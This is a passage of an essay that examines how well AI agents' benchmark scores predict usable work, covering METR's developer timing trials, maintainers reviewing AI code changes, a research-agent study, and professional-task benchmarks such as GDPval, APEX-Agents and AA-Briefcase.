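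|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Better benchmark scores went with faster work, but with sharply diminishing returns. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7b version, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, with an uncertainty range from 11% slower to 25% faster. GPT-4o's users were not statistically significantly faster than GPT-3.5's. No assistant significantly changed the number of tasks people finished, perhaps because they had so little time.

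The assistants seemed to save the most time, about 26%, when people were rearranging data. They helped least on algorithmic problems, which came from the HumanEval benchmark itself. People with an AI took 11% longer on those.

People finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the 7b model, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. Some complained that its suggestions were unrelated to their code. Others disliked waiting about ten seconds for a chat response, twice as long as with the other two models, although the delay had no significant effect on their performance. The suggestions people accepted from CodeLlama-34b were more likely to stay in their code than those they accepted from the 7b model.

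Three models are too few to show how well preference predicts speed in general. GPT-3.5 ranked first on both, so a manager who chose the favourite would have done well here. But dropping the least popular assistant would have meant losing a model that probably saved about a minute per task and keeping one that saved no time.

### Experienced developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials in which programmers timed work on their own open-source projects. In the first, from February to June 2025, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks. The developers chose the tasks from their to-do lists, dividing larger projects into pieces of an hour or two. Before starting each task, they estimated how long it would take with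 and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by about 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

These developers knew their projects well and had every chance to notice the delay, so their mistake is a good reason to distrust similar claims from anyone who has only a general impression. The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today, because it covered a small group using early-2025 tools. One participant had doubts about the result even then, and admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The same developer thought that newer models needed far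 less guidance and that it would be a mistake to still cite the result a few months later.

METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts that present the 18% figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any gain, but thinks AI was probably helping these developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

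Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they might have to give it up for half their tasks, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it.

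A trial can miss a large gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The real saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the other five because they can't bear to do the first five without AI, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

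That reasoning depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial showed that they can badly misjudge its overall effect, but people can overestimate a tool on every task and still know where it helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall saving in the second trial at about 6%, and at about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI.

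Even the time measurements are hard to interpret, for other reasons. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some said that the code they wrote with AI differed in quality. Some also said they had chosen different tasks because AI was good at them, and finishing more of those tasks doesn't necessarily produce more value.

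METR has since used surveys as well. In one from May 2026, it asked people how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. It calls surveys "flawed but useful," noting that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

The developers' reluctance to give up AI is strong evidence that they liked it, which would matter to any firm deciding whether its staff will use a tool, but it doesn't show how much time they save. A firm can measure that with a timed trial if enough people will do some of the work without the tool, though the trial won't show whether they would choose to keep using it. To learn both things about its curt agent, the coffee firm would have to ask the manager whether she wants to keep it and check how many customers have paid.

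## Work that passes the tests but is not accepted

Step 2 of the argument in Chiang's novella is that somebody could turn a proven ability into practical work. This is easiest to check in software, because a program can test a piece of code and the person in charge of the project can then decide whether to use it. On an open-source project, that person is the maintainer, who merges a contributor's proposed change, or pull request, into the project, asks for alterations or turns it down.

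The maintainers' decisions give an acceptance rate, the share of finished work that the person who asked for it would use without substantial repair. If an agent's acceptance rate is far below its test score, the agent can do part of the job, but something else is stopping people from using the result.

### What the tests leave to the maintainer

A change has to pass all the hidden tests in a coding benchmark, and these can be quite thorough. One task used by METR, the organisation that timed programmers with and without AI, is to write a function that extracts part of a line of text, counting each emoji as one character. The task has 26 tests. One checks that the first three characters of "hello" come back as "hel". Another checks that the second character in a row of tulip, pizza and pointing hand emojis comes back as the pizza.

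A function could pass all 26 tests and still be a nuisance to the project. The maintainer also wants documentation, formatting that matches the other files, new tests that will catch future mistakes, and code that someone new to the project can follow in two years. Most of that is hard to test automatically.

METR first compared the two standards in its *Research Update* of August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed all the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. The researchers guessed that fixing each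 of the four would take about 26 minutes, a third of the average time people had needed for a whole task. They call these estimates very rough, and none of them maintained the projects.

### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. The models ranged from a mid-2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Their changes covered 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR didn't tell them which changes were by humans and which were by models.

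The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, with two differences. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests. This favored the agents, because missing tests were the one fault that all four passing changes had shared in 2025.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so a rejection in this study is weak evidence that a change was unfit to use. METR corrects for this with a division:

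corrected acceptance = share of AI changes accepted / share of human changes accepted

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Dividing by 0.68 is meant to add back the good changes that strict or inconsistent reviewers turn down, on the assumption that they reject good AI changes at the same rate as good human ones, about a third.

Acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score with this correction and 34.9 points below it without. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of problems and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% with the correction. The maintainers therefore rejected roughly six in ten of the changes that had passed, or four in ten with the correction. METR summarizes this by saying that they would reject about half.

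The correction can err in either direction. A maintainer who recognises an old human change may approve it too readily, which raises the baseline and makes the agents look worse. But maintainers may also have accepted some bad AI changes, and dividing by the baseline magnifies those mistakes along with the correct approvals. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 human changes. Sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the gap would still be about 16 points.

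METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed changes to 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests far more often, but it focused on problems that a model kept failing. If some of the failed changes deserved acceptance, the true gap is a little smaller.

METR had asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable, so it could repeat the analysis counting any change that was more than 80% of the way there. This lower bar should reduce the effect of any fussiness about details. About 85% of the human changes met it, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

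### Wrong, unusable and unwanted

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the bug, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.

An employer would want to know which of these had happened. Suppose the coffee firm's manager asks for a spreadsheet that flags late payers. If it flags customers who have paid, the work is wrong. If it flags the right customers but nobody can work out how to change it when a contract goes from 30 days to 60, the work is correct but needs repair before the firm can use it. The spreadsheet could also be correct and easy to change, but not what she needed, which was a list of people to phone that afternoon.

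A model's test score can improve without more of its work being acceptable. The share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the newer one passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models, which a buyer comparing only test scores would have missed. Few changes in this study could have been unwanted, because each project had already decided that the bug was worth fixing.

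METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR is confident only that the horizon is much longer when based on the tests.

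The evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker. Corrected acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the leading model at its release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, corrected acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

The blog Entropic Thoughts draws a stronger conclusion from the same data: models had not got better at programming for over a year. It bases this on its finding that a flat line predicts the recent acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the improvement in code quality from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against it.

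### One attempt, old models

The best objection to METR's study, which METR itself raises, is that the agents had only one attempt. A human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and submits a better version. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. With patient editing, the same models might have produced good work, but the study measures how much of their work is usable as delivered. An employer who relied on test scores to estimate that would have greatly overestimated it.

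The study also stops at Sonnet 4.5. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better?* objects that most people noticed a jump in quality with the later Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The commenter merges everything an agent writes for one-person projects and deals with any problems afterwards. Whether work is accepted depends on who is deciding. Large open-source projects have high standards because hundreds of people have to work on the code, while a small firm might happily use changes that pytest's maintainers would refuse.

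Nobody seems to have repeated METR's comparison using 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task and defined what "mergeable" meant for their own projects. Their marking schemes, according to AI Beat (2026), cover whether a change works, avoids breaking anything, is tidy, has sound tests, keeps to the task and is good code. The benchmark checks an agent's tests by running them on broken code to see if they fail. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that each change gets a weighted score, which drops to zero if the change fails any requirement that the maintainer would insist on.

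The early results were low. Tech Stackups' *FrontierCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on a set of tasks called Diamond, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. These figures can't be compared with METR's, because FrontierCode deliberately uses hard tasks and grades the solutions against a marking scheme instead of asking a maintainer to decide on each change. Cognition also has a commercial interest in showing that older benchmarks are inadequate. But the results make it unlikely that the models of early 2026 had solved the problem of code quality.

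### What a merge is worth

GitHub records many more real decisions about agents' changes than four paid reviewers can provide, but those decisions don't always reflect the quality of the work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several studies of that record. Projects accept agents' changes less often than human ones, even when the same people submit both to the same projects. But many of the rejections happen because reviewers lose interest or somebody else has already submitted the same fix. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 717 changes inspected by hand, and adds that people often helped with the successful ones, by commenting or editing the code themselves.

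Some rejections may be due to the agent's reputation. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looks at files that set up servers and networks. Within the same projects, maintainers merged changes less often when an agent had openly written them, but not when the agent's part was undisclosed. Maintainers may scrutinize work more closely when it carries an agent's name, or developers who let the agent sign may supervise it less. If maintainers are harder on agents, this is the closest coding comes to step 4 of the argument, in which people avoid a worker they don't like. Reputation probably explains little of METR's gap, because METR hid the source of each change, although an experienced reviewer could sometimes guess it.

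Acceptance can also make an agent's work look better than it is. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents claimed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Twenty-eight of the changes included tests, but in 17 of those the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show an improvement. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and found that the odds of a later repair were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. Very little at the time of merging distinguished the changes that would need repair. The agent that made the original change also made about 70% of the repairs, which gives some support to METR's view that agents can improve their work when someone points out a fault.

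### Research with sound engineering and no answer

Each bug in METR's study came with a description of what was wrong. Much professional work starts from a vaguer request, and the worker has to decide what counts as a good answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested an agent on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. Each paper's original authors then marked the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

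The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. Nine of eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

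The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to build an alarm that would go off when a certain kind of model for tabular data became less accurate on new data. The alarm had to depend on something special about that kind of model. The agent tried six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the model's inner workings were no help and proposing an alarm that ignored them. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data (0.5 is no better than chance).

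So the agent's code ran well, but its work had all three kinds of failure. It was not what the researchers wanted. Part of the paper was also wrong. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The paper was also hard to use, because he couldn't quickly tell what mattered in it.

Feedback didn't make the paper acceptable. The agents could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half their model budget unspent. This is evidence that they really did lack an ability, and that they needed more than a patient reader. But the only advice on the science came from machines, and a supervisor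 who had insisted on real data on the second day might have got a better paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already settled on their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. They had no human baseline like METR's, which would have been useful because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline, and a second run of the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. That agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days.

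### Success with a person standing by

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents did on tasks that the company's own staff gave them, as judged by an AI classifier. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

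In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart as showing that agents finished 86% of tasks without help when the tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes, and that the rate fell to 80% at about 15 minutes. Based on benchmark results, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed on 80% of tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He also sees no clear improvement in July compared with the whole period.

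Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like. OpenAI's staff set whatever tasks their work required, while benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a definite end. An intervention is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have saved the agent from a dead end or changed their mind about what they wanted. If the result was good enough to use, it still counts as accepted work, and the interruption counts as part of the human time spent on briefing, steering and checking. Naam's figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how long an agent can be left alone, but it understates how much usable work people get from one.

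METR later studied research at Anthropic and concluded, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Critics point out that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version and that its spending on computing was growing even faster. If METR is roughly right, agents that still need rescuing can be very valuable to the people who rescue them. But the measured progress is on well-specified tasks, so it gives little indication of whether the newer models would do better with a question like the ones Kirgis and colleagues set.

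## Tests built from whole jobs

The person who writes an exam question has already done much of what a job would involve, by putting all the facts on the page and giving the question only one meaning. The candidate doesn't have to make sense of a spreadsheet that somebody else built in a hurry, or explain the answer to a customer who relied on it.

When the coffee firm's manager tells her agent to chase late payers, she leaves all of this to it. The agent has to find out who has paid, decide what "late" means, and search a contracts folder where three people have named files in three different ways. If the hotel rings the next day to complain, somebody has to take responsibility for the email.

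In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe two properties of work that the exam leaves out. Openness is how much of the information and rules an agent has to discover for itself, and persistence concerns when its responsibility for the work ends. A maths problem has almost no openness or persistence. Since 2025 several groups have built benchmarks from whole pieces of professional work, which have far more openness than an exam but very little persistence.

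### Finished work, side by side

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. OpenAI has published 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. An expert grader compares a model's finished work with a professional's, picks the better one and explains the choice in writing. The grader can take style and format into account, so a correct report can lose because it is unpleasant to read.

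OpenAI found in 2025 that the best models were approaching the professionals in quality. By December, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discussed a win rate of 70.9%.

A win means only that an expert preferred the model's version, so the win rate isn't the share of the work a model can do. Both versions may have been good enough to use, or neither, and the win rate doesn't show how bad the losing ones were. The business site Under30CEO reports two further criticisms from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that later built a rival benchmark. Each GDPval task supplies every detail the model needs, although gathering those details is a large part of most jobs. The experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks, while two people choosing at random between two reports would agree half the time.

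The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025, tests agents on paid freelance projects and scores them on whether a client would accept their work. METR's maintainers made a similar judgment about code. This measure can give a different result from a win rate, because a client might reject a logo that is better than a careless freelancer's or accept one that is worse than a brilliant freelancer's.

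### A share price, from brief to mark

*APEX-Agents* describes a benchmark in which agents have to find the files they need. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built it at Mercor, a company with a marketplace of professional experts. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on a realistic project, with one member playing the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced the spreadsheets and slides the customer wanted. The files from each project, 166 on average, became a "world" for agents to work in. The benchmark has 33 worlds and 480 tasks, with a third of the tasks from each profession.

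In one banking task, the agent must calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, to two decimal places. This ratio is the share price divided by the profit per share. The agent must use the share price implied by a discounted cash flow model instead of the market price. Such a model is a spreadsheet that estimates a company's value from the cash it should produce in future. The profit per share must be the "diluted" figure, which allows for new shares that staff and others have a right to, and must come from the annual accounts dated 23 December 2025.

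So the agent has to find the right spreadsheet and the right set of accounts, take one number from each, divide, round and reply. If the spreadsheet gives a price of $24 and the accounts give diluted earnings of $0.75, the answer is 32.00. An agent that used a market price of $18 would reply 24.00, and one that used undiluted earnings of $0.80 would reply 30.00, but both wrong replies would look as professional as the right one.

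Before the agent starts, an expert writes a model answer and between one and ten true-or-false criteria, each essential to the task. Banking tasks average about three criteria, fewer than other kinds of task, because more of them call for a single figure. Once the agent has finished, a model identifies what needs marking, which here is the reply. Gemini 3 Flash then judges the reply against one criterion at a time, using the brief and a log of any changes the agent made to files. It doesn't see how the agent reached its answer. For each criterion, it returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Vidgen and colleagues compared 747 of these verdicts with those of human experts, and 98.5% matched.

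In January 2026 the best agent, which also ran on Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion on 24.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so on 23.0%. Experts who tried a sample of tasks they had not written took an average of 1.37 hours on each.

Unlike an exam question, the Kenvue task requires the agent to find the facts and use other people's files. But the brief leaves very little to decide, and even gives the date of the accounts. The agent's responsibility also ends with its reply, so it doesn't have to explain to a client the next day why the ratio looks so high.

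### Nearly right and entirely right

Gemini 3 Flash met all the criteria on 24.0% of tasks, while the same work met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task. The gap between two such scores can be much wider when a task has many criteria, because missing just one keeps the task from counting toward the first score.

If an agent has a chance p of meeting each criterion, and the criteria are independent, its chance of meeting all n of them is pⁿ. With 20 criteria, that gives:

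| Average share of criteria met | Share of tasks with all 20 met |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that gets each point right 90% of the time therefore produces faultless work about one time in eight. The table also shows how suddenly an all-criteria score can rise. If the agent's average improves from 90% to 99%, it goes from rarely finishing a job without mistakes to usually doing so.

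Real criteria are not independent. If an agent meets 90% of criteria on average, its faults could all fall on the same tasks, leaving 90% of tasks perfect, or they could be spread at exactly two per task, leaving none perfect. The APEX results are closer to the first pattern. An agent with a 39.5% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria would meet all four about 2% of the time, far below Gemini 3 Flash's 24.0%. Part of the difference arises because some tasks have only one criterion and some are easier than others. Faults also cluster because an agent that opens the wrong accounts will get everything that depends on them wrong.

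Which score an employer should use depends on whether the good parts of the work can be used without the bad ones. If the coffee firm's agent writes 36 good reminders out of 40, the firm can send the 36. But if a contract has 36 sound clauses and four bad ones, the firm can't simply use the sound ones, particularly if nobody knows which four are bad. The average also gives agents a higher score, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now uses it as the main measure for ranking models on APEX.

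For legal work, Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks models, reports something in between. It runs 120 private tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company, and gives both the share of work that meets every criterion and a near-pass rate for work that misses no more than one or two. A lawyer can often add a missing point in a few minutes. Work with an invented fact of any importance scores zero on both measures, which seems right, since the lawyer would first have to discover that the fact was false.

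A similar problem is that an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the APEX tasks on a typical attempt, 40.0% at least once in eight attempts, and only 11.0% all eight times. It evidently could do many of the tasks that it failed on a given attempt. But an employer can't benefit from that by running the agent eight times unless somebody can tell which of the eight answers is right, and working that out is much of the job. Artificial Analysis accounts for this inconsistency in a data analysis test by running each of the 80 tasks five times and counting a task as solved only if the model is right every time.

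### Looking through thousands of files

In June, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced AA-Briefcase, which gives agents a much bigger mess of files to search. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The projects come with nearly 2,000 source files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, and some of these contradict each other. Some requirements appear only in the files, so an agent has to work out part of what people want as well as how to produce it.

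Artificial Analysis gives the work three marks. The first comes from a list of checks on whether the agent followed instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The other two come from comparing the work with another model's submission, one for the quality of the analysis and one for presentation. Separate marks make it possible to spot a slide deck that looks good but has the wrong numbers.

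The best model in June, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half the checks. Weak models often missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. Stronger ones usually produced the document but missed some of the required content. Fable 5 inspected how its work looked an average of 21 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once every ten tasks, so it often submitted documents without looking at them.

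This searching was part of the difficulty. The better models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the brief and about 40% of those that required five or more files. But checks that require that many files are probably harder in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the searching.

Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, isolated it with an experiment. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and set eight tasks based on events there. In half the runs, the agent received only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically nine. In the other half, it received all the files an employee in that post could see, which numbered in the hundreds. The models were Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

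The agents met 76.7% of the criteria with the chosen files and 68.0% with the full set. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria with the chosen files and 72.8% with the full set. Once they had found the evidence, they did about equally well, so the search accounts for the whole difference. With only eight tasks, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 16 points. On one task, the agents did better with the full set.

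An office could recover those nine points by having somebody who knows the filing point the agent to the right documents, though this would take some of that person's time. Even when given the documents, the agents missed almost a quarter of the criteria. The better models on AA-Briefcase also failed nearly half the checks that they could have passed using the brief alone. So these agents failed partly because they lacked ability and partly because they couldn't find what they needed, and tidier filing would fix only the second problem.

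So missing context probably explains only a modest part of the gap between a 70.9% win rate on GDPval and 24.0% on APEX a month later. Differences in scoring may explain much of the rest. A GDPval model has to beat a professional, who also makes mistakes, while an APEX agent has to meet every requirement on a list.

Five weeks after AA-Briefcase launched, Claude Opus 5 held the top three places at its three highest effort settings, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The gains came mainly from better analysis and more checks passed, while presentation improved less. By December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with a rating of 1,811 against 1,653 for Opus 5. The ratings show that newer models do better than older ones, but they don't measure how often a model now completes a whole task without a fault.

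A project's tasks follow one another week by week, but even here each model does every task in a separate run, without its own earlier submissions. It never has to build on or explain a mistake it made in week one.

### Specialist software and eight-hour assignments

Much professional work happens in programs that few office workers open. Agents' Last Exam, a test from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, takes its tasks from the careers of people in 55 non-physical fields. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* mentions 3D modelling in Siemens NX, brain-scan analysis in FSLeyes and visual effects in Adobe After Effects. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, the researchers wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people at almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

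In July 2026 the best agents completed about one task in four. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness, with an average score of 42.8%. In another harness, Ale Claw, it passed 23.0% but averaged 45.8%, so which harness did better depends on the measure used.

On 21 October, GPT-6 Astra was in first place with 59.3% on AnotherWrapper's *Agents' Last Exam* page, which collects benchmark results. The page doesn't show whether this is the pass rate or the average score. If it is the pass rate, the best result more than doubled in about three months. If it is the average, the best result rose by about 14 to 17 points, which would still be a lot.

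SemiAnalysis released its own benchmark, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO reports that the tasks cover eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, law and finance, and that each task has a default time limit of eight hours. In one task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to search around 2,000 files for the facts, much as a junior associate would. The best overall score was 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in both finance and law.

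Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology and software engineering and GPT-6 Astra in materials science. SemiAnalysis also found that safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. A filter can stop a model from doing work it is able to do. A customer in one of those fields would lose the work whether the model was blocked or incapable, but if a filter was the cause, access to a less restricted version could solve the problem, though it would not help in finance.

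### The jobs and habits that benchmarks miss

Most benchmarks for agents are still about programming. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Management work, which they estimate is 88% digital, made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%. GDPval, the benchmark with the broadest coverage in the study, includes just under half of the 23 families of occupations.

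A language model did the matching, though human checkers agreed with it about 90% of the time. Counting examples also gives more weight to large benchmarks, regardless of how much they influence developers. But the imbalance is too large for either limitation to fully explain. Wang and colleagues attribute it mostly to people preferring to build tests from tasks that are easy to specify and check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on maths and code for the same reason.

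The study found a similar imbalance in skills. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. An unpleasant agent would presumably do worst at that skill. Chiang's Drayta could get full marks on nearly all of these tests if they were about puzzles. Artificial Analysis does rate models' personality and communication style, but in a separate benchmark from the one that rates their finished work.

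A model's score can also mislead a buyer because the buyer gets a product, which includes a harness as well as the model. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and deliberately left the requests as vague as the companies had made them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, its maker's own harness, the best result among the 14 combinations of model and harness they tried. It scored 53.45 in Codex.

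So a firm that tried Opus 4.6 in Codex could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked an ability, when different software would have fixed the problem. The effect isn't always so large. GPT-5.5's pass rate on Agents' Last Exam differed by only one point between two harnesses. In *AlphaEval*, scores depended far more on the kind of work than on the harness, with 62.0 in technology research and 30.0 in human resources. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI companies, and 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model had improved their product.

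### How much to make of a low score

The usual complaint about these benchmarks is that they are too harsh. An agent on APEX or GDPx works alone and gets no credit for a task if it misses one requirement, whereas in an office someone would answer its questions and correct the occasional wrong figure. That is a good reason not to read 12% as the share of the work in which an agent is useful. A draft that meets most of its requirements can save hours, though how many depends on the time someone spends finding its faults, which none of these scores include.

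In other respects, the tests are easier than real work. An APEX world always contains every file the task requires, and the brief makes clear what the agent should deliver. In a real job, the customer may change their mind partway through, or a file may be on the laptop of a colleague who has left. It's hard to know whether help from colleagues would outweigh these difficulties, and the balance probably differs from one job to another.

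A low score at launch also partly reflects how people write tests. The APEX experts could try their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise the tasks in response. Those three models then scored about 18%, and the two that did best, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were not among them. That may be a coincidence, since Grok 4 wasn't in the group either and did worse. But a benchmark that every model passes at launch is of little use, so benchmark makers aim for difficulty, and new benchmarks will keep producing headlines about how badly agents do. Comparisons within one test, such as between the two sets of files in *WorkWorlds*, don't have this problem.

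Models also rank differently on different tests. On Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, the company's own version of the Mercor test, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scores 59.1%, well ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash in second place with 47.1%. On AA-Briefcase, Qwen4 Max is ninth, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did poorly for a model of its general ability. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because answering a precise question from a banker is a different job from assembling a board presentation out of old emails. Still, the disagreement means that neither table can be read as a ranking of workers.

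Several of the test makers also have a commercial interest in the scores. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts, and low scores on professional work help it sell them. OpenAI, which made GDPval, sells models and so benefits from high scores. Vidgen and colleagues published their tasks, model answers and marking schemes, so outsiders can check the marking. Developers can also train on the tasks, which may account for some of the later improvement.

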